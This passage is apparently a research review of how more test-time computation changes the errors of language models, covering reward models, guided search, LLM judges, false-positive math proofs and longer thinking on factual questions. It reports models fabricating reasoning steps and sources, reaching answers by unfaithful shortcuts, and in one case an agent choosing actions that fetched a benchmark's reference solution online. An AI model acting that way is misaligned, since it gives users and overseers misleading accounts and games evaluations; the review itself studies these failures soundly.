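Other results from Gui and colleagues suggest that the effect of choosing the highest-scoring answer depends on which model wrote the answers. They analysed public data in which 13 reward models scored answers to five sets of tasks. The data had 32 answers per question from four models released in 2024 or earlier. On short Python programs, those that the reward model Eurus-7B scored highest were correct more often than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them, but less often than average when Claude 3 Haiku did.

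In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task set, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was at least as accurate as the average answer. All six exceptions were on MBPP+, a set of Python tasks. With Eurus-7B, accuracy peaked at two samples and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by 32. Three other reward models lowered accuracy even with only two samples to choose from, and with 32 samples they lowered it by between 8 and 17 points.

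These six scored code poorly in general. They ranked a correct program above a wrong one between 39% and 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The invented reward model above differs because its fault is rare, and 32 answers per question are too few to show how common such reward models are. In this data, ordinary ranking accuracy predicted which combinations would benefit from a limit on N almost as well as the new measure of the top scores. On the six bad combinations, limiting N gained 9.2 points on average, and hedging gained about the same.

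### Search guided by a scorer

In guided search, the scorer's mistakes take effect before the solutions are finished. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares beam search with plain repeated sampling, using two 7B models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and two kinds of scorer. One kind estimates the chance that a partial solution will reach the right answer, and the other estimates whether each step is correct.

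Search did better than repeated sampling when each produced a single solution. On GSM8K, with the step scorer, it led by more than 20 percentage points. But repeated sampling had overtaken it by 16 solutions and was about 5 points ahead at 32. On MATH, search trailed at 32 solutions by around 20 points with one scorer and nearly 30 with the other. The comparison favors search because it counts only finished solutions, and not the eight candidates that search generated at every step for each path it kept.

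These figures are for coverage, so they don't depend on choosing a final answer. Search fell behind because the scorer removed every partial solution that could still succeed. The researchers completed each partial solution several times and counted it as viable if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, the scorer discarded all the viable partial solutions at some step. This test is lenient, since a flawed partial solution can reach the right answer by luck, but the result points to selection as the main cause.

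Search fell furthest behind repeated sampling on hard problems, the ones it is supposed to help with. With DeepSeekMath and the scorer that estimates eventual success, it trailed by 3 points on the easiest level of MATH and by 24 on the hardest. The study didn't examine whether the wrong solutions that survived the search were more convincing than those from repeated sampling.

### Language models as judges

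A general language model can judge the answers in place of a trained reward model. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight such judges on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers to MATH-500 problems. Of the 11,015 wrong answers, a third were accepted by at least six judges.

A majority vote among judges amplifies the verdict most of them would give. Suppose each call goes to one of the eight judges at random. A wrong answer that six of them accept has a 75% chance of passing one call, but a 95% chance of passing a majority vote of nine calls. For a wrong answer that only two accept, the chance falls from 25% to 5%.

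Let T_k be the probability that a majority of k calls accepts a correct answer, and F_k the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If a share p of answers is correct, the precision of acceptance is

p·T_k / (p·T_k + (1 − p)·F_k)

Going from one call to k calls lowers this precision exactly when voting increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones (F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1).

On MATH-500 as a whole, the judges met this condition. Going from one call to nine raised the share of wrong answers they accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. The share of correct answers accepted rose proportionally less, from 93.1% to 95.5%. The whole system's success rate barely changed, however, moving by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the success rate by 4.8 points at N = 64.

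Validation can also overstate how well a judge selects answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied 5,000 prompts with four answers each. The judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but its selections achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over a random pick. Much of that correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and the judge gave tied scores in two-thirds of comparisons. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge to compare the answers directly instead of scoring each one raised the share of possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%.

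Direct comparison may work less well with more candidates or longer ones. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that judges of research agents' work were less accurate at picking the one sound piece from a larger set than from a pair. In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), a judge that scored four answers did worse than taking the first answer, though only by one question out of 30.

Judges accept wrong answers partly because the answers come with explanations. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge proposed answers to questions about images, and varied only the explanation that came with each answer. The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers that had no explanation, 29.7% of those with a plain justification, and 28.6% of those with a step-by-step rationale. Explanations that used persuasion techniques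 had no greater effect than plain ones. Two of the judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when an explanation was included.

The explanations also made the judges less likely to reject correct answers. On average, the explanations made judges more lenient but didn't clearly change how well they told right answers from wrong ones, and overall accuracy fell by less than two points. This leniency matters most for a system that accepts or rejects answers one at a time. In best-of-N, every candidate usually has an explanation, and a uniform rise in scores wouldn't change the ranking. Selection would suffer only if some wrong answers gained more from their explanations than correct ones did, which Cai and colleagues didn't test.

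### What the selected errors look like

Most of these studies count wrong selections without examining them. Gui and colleagues, however, compared the wrong programs that the six poor reward models scored highest with other wrong programs. The high-scoring ones were about 13% longer and slightly more likely to be valid Python, define the requested function and include a description of it. This polish fits the idea that selection favours persuasive errors, but the differences were mostly small, and nobody tested whether a programmer would find these programs harder to reject.

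In another experiment, a reward model called Tulu-3 scored answers to MATH-500 without seeing the questions. Accuracy peaked at four samples and then fell by 6 points. The highest-scoring answers were shorter than the rest, had fewer equations and less often marked the final answer clearly, which suggests that a wrong answer can score highly without looking convincing to a reader.

Yu, Wu and Block show one wrong answer that their reward model ranked first out of 1,000. In the problem, which involves three people's laundry, Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The answer states this correctly but then halves David's amount instead of Sarah's, in tidy numbered steps where a hurried reader might well miss the mistake. One example can't show how common such errors were. This answer also ignored the required format, which is probably why caution moved it down to 996th place.

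The most direct measurement of how the kinds of error change comes from Khattar and colleagues, who used simulated robot tasks. A model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a simulator predicted and scored the result of each. The researchers deliberately made the simulator inaccurate, then distinguished two kinds of error: selecting an unsafe movement that the simulator had correctly predicted to be unsafe, and selecting one that it had wrongly predicted to be safe.

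Across all tasks and all three types of inaccuracy, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. But on the tasks where the researchers logged every candidate, unsafe choices that the simulator had missed became more common. In one comparison that reused the same situations and allowed only movements predicted to be safe, the number of these unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Part of that increase may come from situations where none of the first five candidates was predicted to be safe. The system selected nothing in those situations, and the researchers left them out of the count.

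Selection by a capable model can also work without any such shift. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), an agent proposed four or eight actions at every turn of a programming task, and a stronger model picked one to carry out. For agents based on Qwen3.6-35B, the pass rate rose from 47.5% with no selection to 55.2% with eight candidates. The share of failures that were finished but wrong submissions, rather than runs that crashed or ran out of time or context, fell from 86% to 77%. For K2-Horizon, a larger model, the pass rate rose from 73.3% to 76.7%, but wrong submissions went from 76% of failures to 90%, because they stayed about as frequent per task while the other failures became rarer.

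The researchers also had a model check all 2,300 passing attempts for reward hacking, such as edited tests or copied solutions. It flagged 17, and the rate was no higher with selection (0.7%) than without (0.9%). The checker was a slightly different version of one of the two selecting models, so it could share that model's blind spots. In one flagged attempt, the selecting model chose an action that tried to reach the benchmark's online repository, reasoning that the source code there probably defined the expected answer. It then kept choosing actions that led the agent to the reference solution.

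## Correct answers reached by invalid mathematics

Most mathematics benchmarks check only a model's final answer against a reference answer. This makes grading easy, but it gives full credit to correct answers reached through invalid steps. These false positives matter to anyone who wants a proof or a method to reuse on other problems.

Sampling more solutions makes it more likely that at least one reaches the right answer by invalid reasoning. Suppose each sample reaches the right answer by valid reasoning with probability a and by invalid reasoning with probability b. With N samples, benchmarks measure coverage as 1 − (1 − a − b)^N, but the probability that at least one sample is valid is only 1 − (1 − a)^N. If a model never finds a valid solution (a = 0) but reaches the right answer by invalid reasoning in 1% of samples, measured coverage at 256 samples is 92% and true coverage is zero.

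Even random guessing can score well when a program gets many attempts at each problem. Answers on AIME, an American math competition for high-school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked them at random would be right once in a thousand attempts on average, but with 1,024 attempts per problem its coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct answer) would be about 64%.

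### Checking solutions by hand

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (EMNLP 2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues had people check the working of solutions with correct answers. They used three general-purpose Llama models and three Qwen models specialized in mathematics, with 100 problems from MATH, 90 from AIME and 100 from the olympiad-level Omni-MATH.

The researchers increased the budget in four ways. They sampled whole solutions and chose an answer either by best-of-N or by a vote that added up a reward model's scores for each distinct answer. They also built solutions step by step under a scorer's guidance, using either a beam search that explores several separate branches or Monte Carlo tree search, which divides its effort between promising steps and neglected ones.

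Annotators marked a solution as a false positive if it reached the correct answer but skipped essential steps or contained invalid reasoning, a calculation error or a misunderstanding of a concept. They accepted solutions in which the model corrected its own mistake. They could also overlook minor errors that didn't affect the answer. Because every false positive has a correct final answer, this exception left a lot to their judgement.

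Measured and true accuracy both generally rose with N, but a gap between them remained at every budget and with every method. This gap doesn't mean that right answers became less trustworthy. But even if the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stays constant, the mix of errors changes as accuracy rises. If that share is 16% and measured accuracy rises from 20% to 80%, these false positives grow from 3% to 13% of all problems, and from 4% to 39% of all failures (wrong answers plus false positives).

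With 256 samples per AIME problem, the smallest Qwen model got 25 answers right, but 4 of them (16%) came from flawed solutions. A related model, trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone, got 27 right, of which 7 (25.9%) came from flawed solutions. The second model therefore produced one fewer valid solution, though differences this small could easily be chance.

False positives were more common on harder benchmarks. This suggests that they are also more common on problems that a system answers only after many samples, as they are in code, though Wang and colleagues didn't test that directly. Measured coverage was far above best-of-N accuracy, but the gap was smaller when they counted only valid solutions, so false positives inflate coverage more than best-of-N accuracy. Even a perfect selector would therefore improve accuracy less than the coverage curve suggests.

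The study has little on models that reason at length. With 64 samples per problem, a version of DeepSeek-R1 gave 69 correct answers on AIME. For two of these, the written solution contained an error that the preceding reasoning did not. Many of the other solutions left out so much that the annotators found them difficult to verify.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled a small Qwen model up to 1,024 times per problem and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check the reasoning. On the 2024 AIME problems, measured coverage kept rising, but coverage by valid solutions levelled off at around 64 samples. At 1,024 samples, coverage by valid solutions was 26.7%. Measured coverage was 31.2 points higher, at about 58%, which is less than 1,024 random guesses per problem would be expected to achieve.

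Training the model to satisfy a checklist for each problem's reasoning raised valid coverage to 62.6%. Gemini both wrote the checklists and graded the solutions, so the model may partly have learned to produce what Gemini scores highly. However, a manual check found no sign that Gemini's grading was biased towards the trained model.

### A flawed solution, step by step

One of the false positives that Wang and colleagues printed concerns a quadratic, f(x) = ax² + bx + c, that stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The task is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c|.

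The model first calculates f(0) = c, f(1) = a + b + c and f(1/2) = a/4 + b/2 + c, each of which must lie between −1 and 1. It then assumes, without giving a reason, that f(0) = 1, f(1) = 1 and f(1/2) = −1. This gives a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, so |a| + |b| + |c| = 17. The model correctly verifies that 8x² − 8x + 1 stays within the limits and concludes that 17 is the maximum.

The answer is right, but the check shows only that 17 is possible and doesn't rule out a larger value. The same argument could have supported a wrong answer. If the model had assumed f equals 1 at all three points, it would have found a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, confirmed that this function stays within the limits, and concluded that the maximum is 1.

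The missing step takes two lines of algebra. The three equations give a = 2f(0) + 2f(1) − 4f(1/2) and b = 4f(1/2) − 3f(0) − f(1). Since each value of f is between −1 and 1, |a| and |b| are at most 8 and |c| is at most 1, so |a| + |b| + |c| can't exceed 17. The solution is incomplete, but it contains nothing made up.

Llama-3.1-70B's solution to an AIME problem is worse. Its seven steps have headings about deriving a formula, simplifying it and using it to calculate a ratio, but they contain no formula or calculation. The solution then gives the correct answer, 245. The steps are fabricated because they refer to results that don't exist.

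### Which flaws are fabricated

| Flaw | Example | Fabricated or incomplete |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slip | Calculating ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as 3.32 instead of 3.85, when only the whole-number part matters | Neither; it is an ordinary mistake |
| Unjustified leap | Assuming which values of f give the maximum | Incomplete, unless the model claims to have done the missing work |
| Guess from small cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting the rule for every n | Incomplete, with the same exception |
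| Invented lemma or citation | Resting a proof on a theorem that doesn't exist | Fabricated |

Mang and colleagues sorted 131 flaws in their model's solutions into six types. The most common, with 34 instances, was failing to check a condition, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 22 were invalid methods that happened to give the right number, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In 21 instances, the model guessed from a few cases.

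Another 21 were "miracle steps", in which the correct expression suddenly appears after confused or unrelated working. To find out where these came from, the researchers had the model answer without reasoning and checked its top 64 candidates. The right answer was among them for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for other false positives. The model may have memorized some of these answers, but the evidence is only correlational.

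Neither study has a category for invented lemmas or citations, perhaps because competition problems seldom require knowledge of the literature. These errors matter more in research. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) examines failures on First Proof, a set of questions that mathematicians drew from their own work and whose answers they graded themselves. The paper notes that a model can base a proof on a false claim without citing any source, so giving the model access to the right papers may not help.

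### Shortcuts and forced conclusions

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* examines what it calls unfaithful illogical shortcuts, in which a model takes a clearly illogical step toward a correct answer without acknowledging it. One example comes from a problem in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates. The task is to find every positive integer n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers.

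Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered that only n = 1 works. For n = 2 it tried one set of values, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upward. This examination was fabricated. It does not appear in the solution, and the model was running without extended thinking, so it had no separate reasoning in which to do it. The model also made a harmless slip for n = 1, proposing b = 3 and c = 2 but calculating with b = 2 and c = 3, which works.

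The researchers tested three pairs of models on 215 Putnam problems whose answers are hard to guess. Each pair had one model that reasons at length and one that doesn't. An automated pipeline flagged possible shortcuts, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. Shortcuts were about 17 percentage points less common in the reasoning models' correct answers than in the other models' correct answers.

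In two of the pairs, the models also differed in training. The third pair compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off and on, which comes closer to isolating the effect of the budget. Turning extended thinking on raised the number of correct answers from 69 to 114 and made shortcuts less common. This is evidence against the idea that longer reasoning makes a model more deceptive, at least in mathematics, though it compares only two settings.

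The strongest models called their own shortcuts illogical when asked about them in a separate conversation. The paper takes this as a sign that the models were aware of the errors when they made them. But they may have noticed the errors only on rereading, as people sometimes do.

A motivated step is easiest to recognize when researchers give the model an answer to reach. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that received a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". It calculated a cosine of 0.8, noted that 4/5 is 0.8, and concluded that the answer was 4. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), models had to produce reasoning that led to a student's wrong answer. One model correctly derived 18, then altered the calculation to reach the required 36.

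Without a known motive, a forced step can look just like a slip. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, print part of a proof by DeepSeek-R1 about positive numbers a, b and c whose product is 1. It concerns the sum

(a + b)/(a + b + 1) + (b + c)/(b + c + 1) + (c + a)/(c + a + 1).

R1 correctly showed that the original sum is at least 3 − S/3, where S is the sum of the three cube roots. It also showed that S is at least 3, which makes 3 − S/3 at most 2. But R1 wrote that 3 − S/3 was at least 2. The original sum really is at least 2, so the reversed inequality led to a true conclusion. The proof alone doesn't show whether R1 was careless or wrote what it needed to finish.

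### Written proofs at larger budgets

Dekoninck and colleagues collected 5,062 proofs by six models and had 13 judges with olympiad experience grade them. On problems with a final answer, they compared each model's final-answer accuracy with its score when a valid proof was also required. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by about 8% under the stricter standard and OpenAI's o3's by almost 30%, although the two had similar final-answer accuracy.

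They also varied the budget of a single model, OpenAI's o4-mini, by having it write up to eight proofs per problem and then choose one. Judging each proof separately raised the share of problems where the chosen proof was correct from 26% to 36%, while comparing proofs in pairs raised it to 47%.

Here a larger budget made convincing-looking failures rarer. Their share of all failures had almost no room to grow, because nearly all of o4-mini's failures were already wrong proofs presented as complete. Only 114 of the more than 1,700 wrong solutions in the corpus contained an admission that the model couldn't solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of those.

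One system could also reject its own proofs. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues entered a system based on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, 2026). It wrote 384 proofs per problem, had two versions of the model judge each proof 16 times in total, and accepted a proof only if every judgement gave full marks. If it accepted none, it revised the best proofs using the judges' criticisms and tried again, for up to eight rounds.

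Official graders awarded the system 30 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. It got full marks on four problems and one point out of seven on each of the other two. On those two, the search had found no accepted proof by the deadline, and the system submitted its best candidate anyway. If it had submitted only accepted proofs, it would have lost two points and made no false claims.

The researchers let the search continue on Problem 6. The proof submitted at the contest had taken 312 million tokens and earned one point. After 1.26 billion tokens, the system found a better proof. Independent mathematicians, who did not have the official marking scheme, gave it four points. This is a rare case of people grading one system's proofs of the same problem at two budgets.

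For a larger comparison, Moshkov and colleagues ran the search on 30 other problems, once with each of three versions of the model and once with all three together. Three models from other companies (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) graded the results out of seven.

| Version | Accepted after round 1 | Points earned | Accepted after round 8 | Points earned | Last proof accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
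| General release | 5 | 34 of 35 | 23 | 145 of 161 | 3 of 7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 | 47 of 49 | 23 | 152 of 161 | 1 of 7 |
| Fine-tuned on proofs | 10 | 70 of 70 | 21 | 147 of 147 | 7 of 7 |
| All three together | 13 | 91 of 91 | 25 | 167 of 175 | 0 of 7 |

Each row uses the same models throughout, so model strength doesn't explain the change. In three of the four runs, the last proof the system accepted was badly flawed. When all three versions worked together, every failure at the end of round 1 was a problem with no accepted proof. By round 8, five problems still had no accepted proof, and two accepted proofs had fallen short of full marks. False positives had therefore risen from none of the failures to two of seven, or one of six excluding a proof that lost a single point for a formality.

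As with code, this may be a selection effect, because the later proofs are for harder problems. The revisions may also have changed the proofs, since a model that revises in response to criticism can remove what the judges object to without fixing what is wrong. Moshkov and colleagues didn't separate these explanations, and there are too few flawed proofs to estimate a rate.

### Whether the remaining errors are harder to detect

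In the run with all three versions of the AI judge, both imperfect proofs got full marks in all 24 judgements. One of these proofs was worthless because it relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. More votes from the same models would probably not have caught the error.

*TMAS* (2026) reports a similar problem with a small Qwen model that checked its own solutions to olympiad problems. The model gave its solutions an average score of 0.854 on problems it never solved and 0.744 on problems it solved at least once. Dekoninck and colleagues found that three of four models were worse at judging their own proofs than other models' proofs.

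AI judges sometimes identify a fatal error but still give generous partial credit, according to *QEDBENCH* (2026), which compares human and AI grading of university-level proofs. A rule to reject any proof with a fatal error might help in such cases.

It is unknown whether human experts also find the remaining errors harder to detect. None of these studies varies one model's budget and measures how many flaws experts miss or how long they take to find them. Experts do miss some errors. When two judges in Dekoninck and colleagues' study disagreed about a proof, the reason was usually that one had overlooked an error.

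Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems on which all of their small model's correct answers had been false positives. On these problems, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers were false positives, compared with 12 of o4-mini's 25. Stronger models can evidently make fewer such errors, but this comparison doesn't show how a larger budget would affect either model, because the models differ in more than budget.

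### Proofs that a computer checks

These errors come from unchecked reasoning, not a lack of mathematical ability. By late 2026, AI systems were solving major open problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that in August OpenAI released its Astra model's results on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, all with proofs checked in Lean.

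Earlier that year, eleven mathematicians released the ten First Proof questions. The answers were in ordinary language, and experts had to review them. Reviewers judged about five of an internal OpenAI model's solutions correct, and a majority of the assessors accepted six solutions from Google DeepMind's Aletheia.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) removes that dependence on reviewers by counting only formally verified solutions, so a larger budget should not add invalid proofs to the count. It gave AI systems $300 per problem to attempt 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It has not yet varied the budget, but it proposes measuring how the number of solved problems grows with the budget and the number of attempts allowed.

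## Longer thinking on factual questions

Someone who asks a model for a date usually can't tell whether the answer is right. On factual questions, "I don't know" is therefore a much safer failure than a wrong answer. If longer thinking leads a model to give wrong answers where it would otherwise have said "I don't know", its failures become harder to notice even if they are no more frequent.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models without web access. It used 800 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on topics from science to television, and 600 from FACTS Parametric, which reflects what people commonly want to know. It also used all 824 questions from FRAMES, many of which require combining several facts, for example to work out which Pink Floyd album came out in the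 year Picasso died.

The researchers lengthened the models' thinking in three ways. For six models, including GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, they raised the effort setting. For Claude Sonnet 4 and two Gemini 2.5 models, they raised the target number of thinking tokens. For five small open models, they appended "Wait" up to 12 times when the model would otherwise have stopped thinking.

The researchers instructed most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise write "I don't know". With this instruction, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of questions, so the researchers left it out for those two. GPT-4o mini graded every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In a sample of 300 responses, its grades differed from human grades in only two.

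### From declining to guessing

For most models, more thinking hardly changed the number of correct answers. At its highest effort, o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens as at its lowest, with almost the same accuracy on all three sets. But wrong answers often became more common. On SimpleQA, their share rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

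If correct answers stay level while wrong ones increase, the model must be declining fewer questions. At low effort, GPT-5 got 41.4% of SimpleQA questions right and 14.9% wrong, so wrong answers made up about a quarter of its failures. If its accuracy stayed the same and its wrong answers rose by 9 percentage points, they would make up about 40% of its failures.

Zhao and colleagues also compared each model's responses to the same question at two levels of effort. On SimpleQA, 95.0% of gpt-oss-20b's new wrong answers were to questions it had declined to answer at low effort. This figure is weaker evidence than the 25-point rise, because a new wrong answer can replace only a correct answer or a refusal, and a model that gets few questions right has few correct answers to replace.

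Each response came from a single run, so this isn't a selection effect. But some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's apparent caution at small budgets came from unfinished reasoning. With 256 thinking tokens, it often ran out before finishing and wrote "I don't know". With more tokens, it finished its reasoning and answered, sometimes correctly and sometimes not.

### Cases where more computation reduced wrong answers

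With longer thinking, two models gave fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA, mostly because they declined to answer more often. The share of wrong answers fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by over 12 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Of the questions each model stopped getting wrong, Grok-3 mini declined to answer 93.1% and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B declined 88.8%. They answered the rest correctly.

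Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more FRAMES questions correctly with a larger thinking budget. One question was who would have been British prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, the model's summarized thinking stopped at her new birth year, 1958, and the model answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson.

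The first stretch of thinking also has a different effect from later ones. With minimal thinking, GPT-5 mini got 82.4% of SimpleQA questions wrong. This fell to 40.6% at low effort, then rose by more than 15 points at high effort. Comparing only minimal and high effort would therefore suggest that thinking reduces wrong answers, while comparing only low and high would suggest that it increases them.

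Parallel sampling had a more consistent effect. Zhao and colleagues had five models answer each question up to 15 times and took a majority vote. Every model gave fewer wrong answers, by about 8 points for GPT-5 mini, mainly because the majority answer was more often "I don't know". A likely reason is that all refusals count as the same answer, while wrong guesses are spread across many dates or names. Extra computation can therefore make a system more or less cautious, depending on whether it is used for more samples or longer ones.

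### How a guess gained support

Zhao and colleagues print gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of AAAI, an association for AI research. The right answer is 1993. At low effort, the model considered several years from 2009 to 2014, leaned towards 2012, and then wrote that it didn't know.

At high effort, the model first suggested 2008, then 2004, then 2008 again. It also wrote that AAAI had named its first Fellows in 2001, a false claim that ruled out the right answer. Eventually it proposed "maybe in 2005", and in the next paragraph it claimed to recall reading that Mylopoulos had become a Fellow that year. Later it suggested that his CV might list the fellowship under 2005, then wrote that the list on AAAI's website included him, adding, "I recall reading that list." It expressed doubt several times, but by the end it was "fairly sure"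 and answered 2005.

The claim about the list is a fabricated step. The model had no list to consult and had written earlier that it had no internet access. A real list would not have supported 2005.

Gemini 2.5 Flash invented sources more openly. With 256 thinking tokens, it declined to answer a question about the bond for Jeffrey Epstein's release from a Florida jail in July 2006. With 512, the summary of its thinking described a "mental simulation" of a search. It then reported that CNN, *The New York Times* and summaries of court documents all gave a figure of $2 million, but the correct figure is $3,000.

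### Whether this is confirmation bias

Zhao and colleagues compare this pattern to confirmation bias, the tendency of people to favour evidence for what they already believe. If the comparison is right, the invented support consists of motivated steps. They write in the paper's ICLR abstract that longer reasoning "can also induce confirmation bias", but in another version they mention only "patterns consistent with" it.

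The more cautious wording is better because the evidence is limited. The analysis of reasoning traces covers one model, gpt-oss-20b. The paper prints high-effort traces for two questions and plots ten randomly chosen wrong answers at each effort level, but doesn't give the number of traces behind its averages.

The other trace shows an early belief hardening more clearly than the Mylopoulos trace, in which the model proposed 2008 before 2005 and then abandoned it. The question asks for the main villain of a game released ten years before *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* by the same developer. That game is *Borderlands 2*, from 2012. The model wrongly dated *Wonderlands* to 2024, settled on a different game from 2014, and invented a villain called "The Ark" and a plot summary supposedly from Wikipedia. Late in the trace it considered *Borderlands 2* and even the correct dates, 2012 and 2022, but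 it dismissed this evidence with the nonsensical objection that "2022 is not 10 years prior" and went back to The Ark.

The researchers also measured how far into a trace the final wrong answer first appears. On SimpleQA, the average fell from 45.7% of the way through at low effort to 17.2% at high effort, and on FRAMES from 68.2% to 26.3%. They took this as a sign that longer reasoning reinforces an answer the model reached early.

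However, these positions are relative to the length of the trace, and the SimpleQA traces were more than eight times as long at high effort. Suppose a low-effort trace has 100 tokens and a high-effort one has 800. The wrong answer then first appears at about token 46 in the short trace and token 138 in the long one. By this rough calculation, the model wrote the answer later at high effort. Even if the answer first appeared at token 46 in both traces, its relative position would fall from 46% to 6% because the second trace is longer.

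The traces also come from different questions, because at high effort the model attempts many that it would have declined at low effort. Zhao and colleagues also found that wrong answers recur more often in longer traces, but a longer trace has more room for repetition. Comparing wrong answers with correct ones would be useful. If correct answers also appear early and recur often, the pattern may just be how the model reasons about any fact.

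To test whether the model's answer shapes the evidence it cites, researchers could copy the trace up to the point where the model first proposes 2005, change the year to 2007 in half of the copies, and let the model finish each copy many times. If the model then cited the CV and the AAAI list in support of 2007, that would be strong evidence that its steps were motivated by the answer. If it kept returning to 2005, it would be more likely that training had left it with a false association between Mylopoulos and 2005.

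Another experiment could remove the invented evidence and check whether the model still answers. This would test whether the evidence makes the model more likely to guess or whether it would have answered anyway. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, report that inventing intermediate facts makes a wrong final answer more likely. Confirmation bias would be the reverse effect, in which the answer influences the facts the model invents.

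The prompt may also matter. It told gpt-oss-20b to answer only when sure, and in both traces the model kept returning to this requirement and then produced more supposed confirmation. Repeating the experiment without this instruction would show whether it makes the model more likely to fabricate evidence.

### What thinking can't add

A person who was never told a stranger's birthday can't work it out by thinking harder. Zhao and colleagues prove a version of this for language models. Let A be the correct answer to a question c, p̂ the trained model, and R̂ its final response. Then

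I(A; R̂ | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The response can't contain more information about the correct answer than the model already has, because every token of reasoning comes from that same model. This holds for repeated sampling as well as for longer reasoning.

The theorem also limits accuracy. If m answers are equally likely beforehand, then

probability of failing to give the correct answer ≥ 1 − (I(A; p̂ | c) + log 2) / log m.

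If a model has no information about a person's birthday and all 365 dates are equally likely, this gives a failure rate of at least 88%. The bound is loose, since a random guess would fail 99.7% of the time, but no amount of thinking can bring the failure rate below it.

The theorem doesn't predict whether the model will answer or decline. But if the model lacks a fact and longer thinking makes it more likely to answer, nearly all of the additional answers will be wrong.

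Models often fail to retrieve facts they have stored. Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning produces correct answers that models would almost never reach without it, even to simple questions that don't require multiple steps. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that in models trained to think at length, thinking recovers 40–65% of facts that the model has stored but can't recall directly. For facts the model hasn't stored, the figure is only 5–15%. This may be why the first few hundred tokens help so much more than the next few thousand, since once the model has retrieved what it can, the remaining questions are mostly about facts it doesn't have.

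Models tend to think longer about facts they don't know. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, many of them obscure. They classed a fact as known if the model was right in at least 75% of its samples and unknown if it was right in less than 25%. On the Arabic questions, gpt-oss-120B used an average of 412 reasoning tokens on unknown facts and 210 on known ones.

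A model's internal state may indicate that it lacks a fact before it starts to answer. For three of the models, Aijaz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the state just before the answer began. Given one fact the model knew and one it had got wrong in every sample, the classifier told them apart 89% to 95% of the time. In principle, a system could use this to decline a question before generating any thinking tokens.

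Longer thinking can reduce factual errors when a model has search tools, because they supply information from outside the model. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions about obscure facts from BrowseComp-Plus, with and without search. With search, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. The share of failures that were wrong answers also fell, from 28% to 17%. Without search, using almost 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the rate of wrong answers by over 10 percentage points.

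### Newer models

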